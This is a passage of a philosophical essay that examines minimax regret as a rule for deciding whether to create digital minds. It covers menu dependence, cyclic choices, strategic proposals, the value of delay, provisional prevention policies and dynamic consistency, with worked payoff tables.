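Partial probabilities don't remove the problem. In *Choice Structures in Games*, Galeazzi and Marti (2023) describe Ida, who is playing a game against Joe and knows only that he will play "right" with a probability between 25 and 100 percent. Her payoffs if he plays left or right are 5 or 0 for $u$, 3 or 0 for $m$, 1 or 3 for $c$, and 1 or 2 for $d$. She judges each action by its worst expected regret over that range, which is 3 for each of $u$, $m$ and $c$, so she is indifferent among them. Without $u$, the worst expected regret is still 3 for $m$ but only 1.5 for $c$, so she strictly prefers $c$. No single ranking of the actions can describe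 both choices, so Galeazzi and Marti represent players by what they would choose from each set of available actions.

Changing the menu can reverse the order of two options only if the developer's range of probabilities leaves open which of them has the higher expected payoff. In the case with the reckless project, creating has a higher expected payoff than abstaining only if the chance of flourishing is above 5/7. If the developer can rule out chances that high, abstaining has the lower expected regret at every remaining chance, and no addition to the menu can make the developer prefer creating. In the running example the threshold is 2/7, and a developer who is sure that the chance of flourishing is above it will never prefer abstaining to creating.

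Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, turns a related idea into a definition by identifying ambiguity with failures of independence. Ambiguity here is uncertainty that a person does not express in a single set of probabilities. On this approach, a choice that shifts with the menu is evidence that the chooser lacks probabilities. This explains the violations of independence, but it does not give the developer a reason to act on them.

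### Choices that go in a circle

If the verdict depends on which options are available, comparing them two at a time may not settle which is best. Anderson and Zachary note that pairwise choices can form a cycle. Pairwise choices also form a cycle in an invented example where a developer can create a hundred digital minds with design A, create a hundred with design B, or abstain, and where there are three possible accounts of what makes a digital mind's life go well.

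| Payoff | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 100 | −50 | −50 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Design B | 50 | −100 | 50 |

When there are only two options, the rule favours the one with the larger maximum advantage over the other. Design A is better than abstaining by up to 100 and worse by at most 50, so the developer prefers A to abstaining. Abstaining is better than design B by up to 100 and worse by at most 50, so the developer prefers abstaining to B. But B is better than A by 100 under the third account and worse by only 50 under the others, so the developer prefers B to A.

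A developer who settled on A could therefore pay a small fee to switch to B, another to cancel and a third to return to A, ending up where it started but poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. The developer can avoid it by comparing all three options at once, since each then has a largest regret of 100 and it has no reason to pay to switch. But to do this, it must know that the other offers are coming. A company that compares each proposal only with its current plan could pay for all three switches without noticing that it was back at A.

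### Which added options can matter

Independence does not fail for every added option. Work on the axioms behind rules like minimax regret goes back to Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951). Takashi Hayashi and Stoye later gave sets of axioms that lead to regret-based rules, and Stoye's include two weaker versions of independence.

Two conditions limit when adding an option can change the choice. The first covers menus without uncertainty, where each option's payoff is the same in every state. Adding another such option cannot change the choice unless the chooser takes it. Lim and Park (2026) set out the second, "Independence of Never Strictly Optimal Alternatives", in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*. If, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one, adding the new one cannot change the choice among the old ones. Minimax regret satisfies this condition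 because such an option never raises the best payoff in any state, so the regrets of the old options stay the same.

This gives the rule some protection against a well-known sales trick. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 106 people could have $6 or a Cross pen, and 36 percent took the pen. When the experimenters offered 115 other people an uglier pen as well, 2 percent took the ugly pen and 46 percent took the Cross pen. The ugly pen would not sway a follower of minimax regret, because it is never better than the Cross pen. Likewise, adding a version of the small-scale option with no monitoring, with payoffs of 30 or −12 instead of 30 or −5, would not change the developer's choice. Maximin safety, Gulko and Leung's own rule, has the opposite weakness, because it protects only against added options that are never the worst.

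Stoye's axiom allows both the reckless project and the protection programme to change the verdict, because each would be the best option in one of the states. So anyone who wants to influence the developer by adding an option has to describe one that would be best in at least one listed state. That rules out decoys, but not options that are terrible in every other state.

Lim and Park go further for choosers who can say how likely each set of data is but not how likely each underlying truth is. They require full independence among options whose payoffs depend only on the data. A developer who could forecast test results, but not what the results mean for the minds' welfare, would be such a chooser. Creating the hundred minds would still fall outside the requirement, because the payoff depends on whether the minds actually flourish.

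### When the menu should make a difference

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that nobody can judge such axioms without knowing the context of the choice, and that many sensible people break independence. In one of his examples, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there are two. In another, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines if the acquaintance also offers cocaine.

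Neither example helps minimax regret much. The guest's act changes with the menu, because it counts as taking the last apple in only one case. The invitation to cocaine provides information about the acquaintance. A proposal for a reckless project could also be informative, since it might show that people who know the technology expect flourishing minds to do extremely well. But in that case the developer should change the payoff of ordinary creation, which is still 40 in the table above.

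Stewart's *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics* uses a closer case, from Derek Parfit, to show that it is reasonable for a verdict to depend to some extent on which options are available. A couple can have no child or have a child with a mild disability, and both seem permissible. If they could also have the same child without the disability, having the child with it seems wrong, though having no child is still fine. Many people would accept this without feeling inconsistent.

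Parfit's couple, however, satisfy a condition that minimax regret violates, which Stewart calls Property α. It requires that an option permissible on a longer menu stay permissible when other options are removed. A new option makes an old one wrong for the couple, but adding the reckless project makes an old option right. The developer chooses to create the minds when there are three options, but that choice stops being permissible if the reckless project, which the developer did not want anyway, is removed. Sen also offered possible counterexamples to Property α, though Stewart thinks others have found good ways to accommodate them. Ordinary cases like the developer's are much harder to find.

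### A weaker condition and an old paradox

Stewart mainly asks whether giving up full independence would help with the paradoxes of population ethics. He replaces it with Path Independence, which says that the order in which people consider the options should not affect which are permissible. One should be able to divide a menu into parts, find the permissible options in each, and then choose among those.

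Minimax regret also fails this test. If a developer compares creating, abstaining and the reckless project two at a time, keeping the winner each time, the developer will end up abstaining whichever pair comes first, but comparing all three at once leads the developer to create.

Stewart shows that Path Independence is already enough to cause trouble for three common judgements, which can be stated using three worlds of digital minds. World A contains a hundred minds with a welfare of 1 each. World A+ contains those hundred and another 101,000 minds with a welfare of 0.001 each. World E contains 101,100 minds with a welfare of 0.002 each.

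- In a choice between A and A+, A+ is permissible, because it only adds lives worth living.
- In a choice between A+ and E, only E is permissible, because it has a higher total (202.2 against 201) and shares it equally.
- In a choice between A and E, E is not permissible, because all its lives are barely worth living.

When all three worlds are on one menu, A+ cannot be permissible, since by Property α it would then be permissible against E alone, contrary to the second judgement. Nor can A be the only permissible option. Path Independence also implies what Stewart calls Aizerman's Axiom, that dropping impermissible options never makes another impermissible option permissible. A+ should therefore still be impermissible after E drops out, but by the first judgement it is permissible against A. The only possibility left is that E is permissible on the full menu, and by Property α it is then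 permissible against A, which contradicts the third judgement. This is a version of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, and the conclusion that E is permissible is a form of the Repugnant Conclusion.

The philosopher Johann Frick would keep all three judgements and choose A from the full menu. He argues that A+ is unjust when E is available, because the same number of minds could have shared a larger total equally, but not unjust when the only alternative is A. This pattern of choices violates Aizerman's Axiom, as Meacham's rule does with the cheap and careful designs. Stewart objects that if the ranking of options may change freely with the menu, some set of rankings will fit any pattern of choices, so the theory rules out nothing. He finds a weaker condition that would allow Frick's pattern while still ruling some patterns out. But the rankings behind the choices would no longer have to be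 transitive, so someone could rank A+ at least as high as A, and E above A+, without ranking E at least as high as A. Most population ethicists are reluctant to give up transitivity.

Menu dependence doesn't help a totalist avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The three worlds involve no uncertainty, so the regret of each is its shortfall from the highest total, and a totalist who follows minimax regret chooses E. The menu can affect how the rule ranks two options only when there is more than one possible state. Someone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has to change how the payoffs count new lives, as critical-level and person-affecting views do.

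### Who decides what is on the menu

If an option that nobody takes can change the verdict, people with an interest in the result will want to add one. Anderson and Zachary warn of this risk when planners choose among projects from several firms. Britain's National Grid, for example, used a minimax regret analysis to help decide each year which electricity network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary's example has three projects, whose benefits add together.

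| Benefit | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Project Y | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Project Z | 0 | −3 | 2 |

With X, Y and Z all available, the planner approves only Y, whose largest regret is 2. If nobody had submitted Z, the planner would approve both X and Y, with a largest regret of 1. A firm that wanted to keep X out could therefore do so by submitting Z, without building it.

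A company that wanted permission to create digital minds could do much the same by drawing up plans for a larger, more dangerous project. Its opponents could respond by proposing an expensive protection programme that would be worthwhile only if the minds suffered. If both options are added to the running example, the largest regrets are 400 for creating, 500 for abstaining, 520 for the protection programme and 1,080 for the dangerous project, so the developer creates the minds. When both sides add options in this way, the side with the more extreme proposal tends to win.

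One defence is to admit only options that somebody would seriously carry out. This excludes plans that are illegal or that nobody would finance, but it is hard to apply to an unwise project that is legal and affordable. To stop options that the rule rejects from setting the standard, the developer could instead strike out the option with the largest regret and apply the rule again. With the reckless project, this restores the original decision to abstain. In the running example, however, creating and the programme tie for the largest regret. If the developer strikes out the programme first, it creates the minds. If it strikes out creating first, the programme's largest regret is 20 and that of abstaining is 80, so the developer runs the programme. It abstains, as it would under the original rule, only if it strikes out both at once.

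People can also disagree in good faith about which options to include. Waiting is an added option, and so is any design a competent engineer could develop with another year's work. A developer who leaves out a real opportunity will understate the regret of abstaining or creating, but if they include every conceivable project, the most extreme one will determine the verdict.

A more reliable defence is to fix a standard for each state before anyone proposes any options, and measure every option from it. An option's score then depends only on its own payoffs, so independence holds. In the running example, the standard could be 100 if the minds would flourish and 0 if they would suffer. The largest shortfall would then be 40 for creating, 100 for abstaining and 120 for the protection programme, and no later proposal could change the order of the first two. This does not contradict the proof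 above, because a shortfall from a fixed standard is not a regret.

The developer would have to defend the standard, though. As with the earlier baselines, only the gap between its two figures matters. If the only options are creating and abstaining, a gap of more than 40 favours creating and a smaller gap favours abstaining. The protection programme reversed the verdict by shrinking the gap from 100 to 20. A developer with a fixed standard could ignore the programme, but then, if the minds would suffer, it would not count failing to provide 80 units of relief as a loss.

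## What if digital minds could be created later?

A developer that does not have to decide today can also study the hundred minds first and create them only if they would flourish. Suppose the study settles the question and the delay reduces the minds' total flourishing by 5 units. If the minds would suffer, the developer creates nobody and loses nothing.

| Payoff | Minds would flourish | Minds would suffer | Largest regret |
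|---|---|---|---|
| Create now | 100 | −40 | 40 |
| Never create | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait and find out | 95 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret favours waiting by a wide margin. The other two options keep their regrets of 40 and 100, because waiting does not raise the best available payoff in either state. Maximin also permits waiting, since its worst payoff is 0. Someone who maximises expected value waits unless the probability of flourishing is above 8/9, about 89 percent.

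### How much delay the rule accepts

More generally, let waiting cost $d$ if the minds would flourish and leave a residual harm $e$ if they would suffer. The harm might come from a few trial minds that the study needs. Waiting has a regret of $d$ in one state and $e$ in the other, so

$$\text{largest regret of waiting}=\max\{d,e\}$$

The developer waits if this is smaller than both $V$ and $S$. For the hundred minds, the smaller of those two is 40, so the developer would rather give up almost 40 percent of the possible flourishing than create the minds without knowing whether they would flourish or suffer. A trial with ten minds would cause at most 4 units of suffering, so the largest regret of waiting would stay at 5.

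If the developer can create some minds now and study the rest, the rule oddly recommends creating a few immediately. With a share $x$ created now, the regret is $5(1-x)$ if the minds would flourish and $40x$ if they would suffer. The two are equal at $x=1/9$, so the developer creates eleven minds now and waits with the other 89. This lowers the largest regret from 5 to about 4.4. Eleven minds may suffer so that the developer can save about half a unit of flourishing, so anyone who already objected to hedging with possible suffering will object more strongly here.

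### When waiting loses

Waiting is useful only for what the developer learns from it. Suppose the study ends in a test that gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and the developer commits to following the result. The regret is 14.5 if the minds would flourish (from the delay and the chance of wrongly abandoning them) and 4 if they would suffer. Minimax regret still favors waiting, and does so until the error rate passes about 37 percent.

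Minimax regret does worse if the study might teach nothing and nobody can say how likely that is. The developer then has to add a state in which the study fails and the minds would suffer. In that state, creating after the failed study has a regret of 40, the same as creating now. Abstaining after a failed study has a regret of 100 if the minds would have flourished. So the best version of waiting only ties with creating now. If the developer knew that the study had a 90 percent chance of failing, waiting and then creating if it failed would have a largest regret of 36, so waiting would win. It is hard to defend a rule that favors waiting when the study has a known 90 percent chance of failing, but not when the chance is unknown and might be tiny.

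A ban, a bankruptcy or a war could also stop the developer from ever creating the minds. If the chance of this is known, the threshold is again about 37 percent, because losing the opportunity is as bad as a test that wrongly rejects the minds. If losing the opportunity is instead treated as one more state on the list, waiting has a regret of 100 in that state, and the rule favours creating now.

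Finally, somebody else might act first. Suppose the rival from the earlier example would make the same hundred minds during the delay, with half the happiness or twice the suffering. The largest regret is then 50 for waiting and at most 40 for creating now, so the developer should go first if doing so would stop the rival.

The speed of learning matters in a less obvious way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when existing people should want someone to launch AI far more capable than humans. He sets digital minds aside, but his model shows what makes any delay worthwhile. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without such a system and 1,400 years with a successful one. If launching today carried a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, his formula gives these delays:

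| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | None |
| 10 percent | About 9 years |
| 90 percent | Under 2 years |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and it need not be long if progress is very fast. If research on digital welfare is advancing at close to the slowest of these rates, the case for delay is much weaker than the figure of 5 suggests.

### Delay on an astronomical scale

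That figure may also look far too small to anyone who thinks digital minds could fill the galaxies. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about $10^{13}$ stars, that each could power computers running $10^{42}$ operations per second, and that a human brain needs perhaps $10^{17}$. On these assumptions, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about $10^{38}$ potential simulated lives, or $10^{29}$ every second. Even with only biological humans, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

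Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care more about avoiding catastrophe than about hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays people can influence last years or decades, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the possible future. A catastrophe could lose all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million is 1 percent of a billion.

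On this scale $d$ is almost zero. If the 100 in the table stood for a billion years of flourishing, a fifty-year delay would reduce it by 0.000005. Minimax regret would then favour waiting more strongly than before, provided that waiting could not itself lose the future. But if a developer lists one state in which haste loses everything and another in which delay does, the largest regret is nearly the same for both options. Bostrom chooses between them by comparing probabilities. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, including a difference of one percentage point, so his argument supports waiting only for someone willing to estimate how the risks change.

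The argument also changes on a person-affecting view. Bostrom points out that existing people benefit from a very good future only if they live to see it, so they have a reason to want speed as well as safety. In the 2026 paper he notes that 170,000 people die every day. A developer who ignores merely possible beings would not regret their lost flourishing, but if delaying digital minds also delayed medicine, $d$ would have to include the loss to existing people.

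### Preventing digital minds for now

Bradford Saad, who ran the expert survey with Lucius Caviola, argues in *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* for a policy of preventing the creation of digital minds only while certain conditions hold. His main reason for making prevention conditional is that the case for it may weaken. Few people now care about such minds, nobody knows much about their interests, and measures that keep powerful AI safe could conflict with treating the minds decently, but all of that could change.

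Saad therefore looks for exit conditions, which would end the prevention when they came about. He sorts them into four kinds:

- The risk of large-scale suffering, or of other disasters, has fallen to a suitably low level.
- New technology, such as reliable ways of monitoring the minds' welfare, has arrived.
- Researchers have enough evidence about which systems are digital minds and whether their lives would be good.
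- Society has institutions that would protect them, or has democratically chosen another approach.

This differs from a halt with a fixed end date, such as the moratorium until 2040 that respondents considered in the expert survey. Saad does not say which conditions to adopt, but he suggests making them stricter if ending the prevention would be hard to reverse, and having a way to revise them as evidence comes in. He also allows that people may need to create some digital minds before the halt ends, to learn from them or to give them a say. Creating them would add to $e$.

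In the table, permanent prevention means never creating digital minds, which has a regret of 100. Provisional prevention means waiting, but only if its exit conditions can be met. If the halt could end only when all experts agreed about machine consciousness, it might never end, and its regret would also be 100.

A commenter on an earlier post by Saad, *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, objected that people are too scared. The commenter argued that one should be roughly indifferent about creating digital minds if good and bad experiences are equally likely, and that waiting for more information is a "moral waste" if good ones are more likely. Someone conceded in reply that the minds' feelings might be good on balance but still opposed creating them soon, partly because they could suffer wrongs other than pain, such as violations of their rights. The same person drew on Bostrom's argument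 that anyone who cares impartially about how much happiness there will be should care far more about the long-run course of events than about a few decades of lost flourishing. On this view, waiting until civilisation is in better order would waste little of the potential.

The running example supports the reply. At even odds, creating now has an expected payoff of 30 and waiting has 47.5. Even an optimistic developer should wait if they are less than 89 percent confident of a good outcome. This assumes that the study succeeds. The forum post *digital minds takeoff scenarios* gives a reason to want more time even without a decisive study, which is that humanity is unprepared for large numbers of digital minds and a slower, later arrival would make it easier to get ready.

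In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad argues that prevention doesn't require a worldwide ban because it comes in degrees, as it does with disease. Many people reject prevention because they think it needs such a ban, which no government is close to adopting. Companies could prefer designs with fewer of the features that suggest a system matters morally, such as continual learning, when this makes little difference to performance. They could also look for training methods that stop those features from arising. Governments could tax the features, make developers liable for mistreatment, or require extra tests and a licence for systems with many such features.

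One objection is that competition will force companies to build whatever works best. Saad replies that developers explore only a small part of the possible designs, and that an industry tends to keep a design once it has built its chips and software around it. He also argues that a morally significant feature and an innocuous substitute may work equally well. He compares this to a builder choosing between cements that set at different speeds when city inspections determine the pace of the work. Both replies are plausible, but neither shows that morally significant features will be optional in the systems that matter most.

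Imperfect prevention does well in the example. If ten of the hundred minds are created immediately anyway and the rest wait for the study, the regrets are 4.5 and 4, so the largest is slightly below the 5 for stopping them all. If half are created immediately, the largest regret is 20, half as much as for creating all hundred now.

Saad also lists problems with prevention. Developers have money at stake, they could move to another jurisdiction, and penalties on the telltale features would encourage them to hide those features while keeping whatever matters morally. Hiding them is probably the worst problem for this argument, since it would damage the evidence that the delay was supposed to produce. Bostrom's list of ways a pause in AI could backfire includes work shifting to less scrupulous groups, enforcement making governments more authoritarian, and a short pause becoming a "permaban".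 He also describes how postponement could go on forever without anyone intending it. Someone who finds immediate drawbacks much more vivid than distant ones may say "not today" each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

### Opportunities that have lapsed

Minimax regret can produce endless postponement even in a chooser with no such bias. Halpern and Leung show how in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, with a student whose exam is in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both. The exam may be hard or easy. Halpern and Leung use algebra, and the following numbers satisfy their conditions:

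| Payoff | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 8 |

On the first day she plays, intending to study the next day. On the second day she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that option from the menu, the largest regret is 4 for studying and 2 for playing, so she plays again. If she keeps it, the largest regrets are 6 for studying and 8 for playing, as they were on the first day, so she studies.

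A developer can run into the same problem. In the earlier example, the minds would gain 40 or lose 100, and the developer chose to create them because a reckless project was also an option. In the morning, all the options are open, and the developer plans to turn the project down and create the minds. By the afternoon, the project has lapsed, but nobody has learned anything new about the minds. The developer will still create them if the lapsed project counts when calculating regret, but will abstain if it doesn't.

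A rule is dynamically consistent if the plan it selects at the start is still one it selects at every later point. Halpern and Leung prove that minimax regret has this property when the chooser learns nothing new and keeps calculating regret against every initial option, including those no longer available. Each option's largest regret then stays fixed, so losing some options cannot change the order of those that remain.

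Many decision theorists would object that a rational chooser considers only the options that are still possible. This is persuasive in the developer's case, because a project that nobody can run any more seems a terrible reason to risk creating a hundred miserable minds. Yet a developer that ignores lapsed options cannot always carry out its plan. Halpern and Leung show this with a pair of problems. Suppose two companies must each choose between payoffs of (1, 2) and (2.1, 1) across two states. One has already turned down (3, 0), and its best plan was to go on to choose (2.1, 1). The other has turned down (0, 3), and its best plan was to go on to choose (1, 2). If both ignore what they turned down, they must choose alike, so at least one abandons its plan.

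Keeping lapsed options on the menu means deciding how far back to go. A company that rejected an even wilder project ten years ago would need a reason to include this morning's project but not the earlier one.

Another remedy is for the developer to predict its own later choices. In the morning, a developer who knows that it will abstain in the afternoon compares only the project and abstaining, and it abstains. It then follows its plan, but only because it has dropped the plan the rule originally selected.

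### Keeping to a plan when evidence arrives

If waiting settles whether the minds would flourish, these difficulties disappear, because only one state remains and the rule picks the best available option regardless of which other options are considered. Imperfect evidence is harder to handle. Suppose the developer plans to follow the test that is wrong one time in ten, and the test indicates that the minds would suffer. Both states remain possible because the test may be wrong. Creating the minds now has a payoff of 95 if they would flourish and −40 if they would suffer, while abstaining has a payoff of 0. If the developer applies minimax regret afresh, the largest possible regret is 40 for creating and 95 for abstaining, so it creates the minds despite the result. Including the lapsed chance to create them earlier raises the figure for abstaining to 100 and doesn't change the choice.

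Lim and Park explain why this happens. Minimax regret guards against every possible probability of suffering. If the result could have occurred in either state, every probability is still possible after updating, so the chooser has learned nothing. A developer that foresees this should not wait, since waiting and then creating regardless yields 95 or −40, while creating today yields 100 or −40. Only a developer that can commit to acting on the test result, perhaps through a regulator that would refuse permission after a bad result, can limit its largest regret to 14.5.

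Sometimes, though, it is better to abandon the plan. Lim and Park discuss a trial, first described by Stoye, in which coin flips assign 1,100 patients to two treatments. The old treatment succeeds in 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one in 99 of 100. Almost anyone would now choose the new treatment. The minimax regret plan, however, calculates how far each group's successes exceed half its size. The excess is 50 for the old treatment and 49 for the new one, so the plan selects the old treatment. Lim and Park show that this choice would be sensible only for someone who believed the treatments' success rates differed by about 2 percentage points, whereas the observed difference is 44. Fair coins would almost never split patients so unevenly, but Lim and Park find that the plan also rejects treatments that pass a conventional test in less extreme samples, especially when success rates are close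 to 0 or 100 percent.

Halpern and Leung noted that nearly every rule except expected value with ordinary probabilities can be dynamically inconsistent. Their later paper gives conditions under which regret rules stay consistent when new information arrives. The chooser must keep counting options that have lapsed and hold a suitable set of beliefs. Roughly, that set must include every combination of the probabilities she allows for the evidence and those she allows for the truth given that evidence. The set of all possible probabilities meets the first part of this requirement, but a chooser who uses it learns nothing from an imperfect test, so consistency alone is not enough.

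Lim and Park's own proposal relies partly on probabilities. The chooser forecasts how likely each test result is, and decides in advance which range of odds to guard against after each one. Suppose the developer will allow a chance of flourishing between 80 and 100 percent after a good result and between 0 and 20 percent after a bad one. After a good result, the worst expected regret is 8 for creating and 95 for abstaining, so the developer creates the minds. After a bad result, the figures are 40 and 19, so it abstains. The developer will now keep to its plan whatever the test shows, without a regulator to enforce it. But the plan depends on the 20 percent limit, which somebody had to choose. If the range after a bad result ran up to 50 percent, the worst expected regret of abstaining would be 47.5, more than the 40 for creating, and the developer would create the minds.
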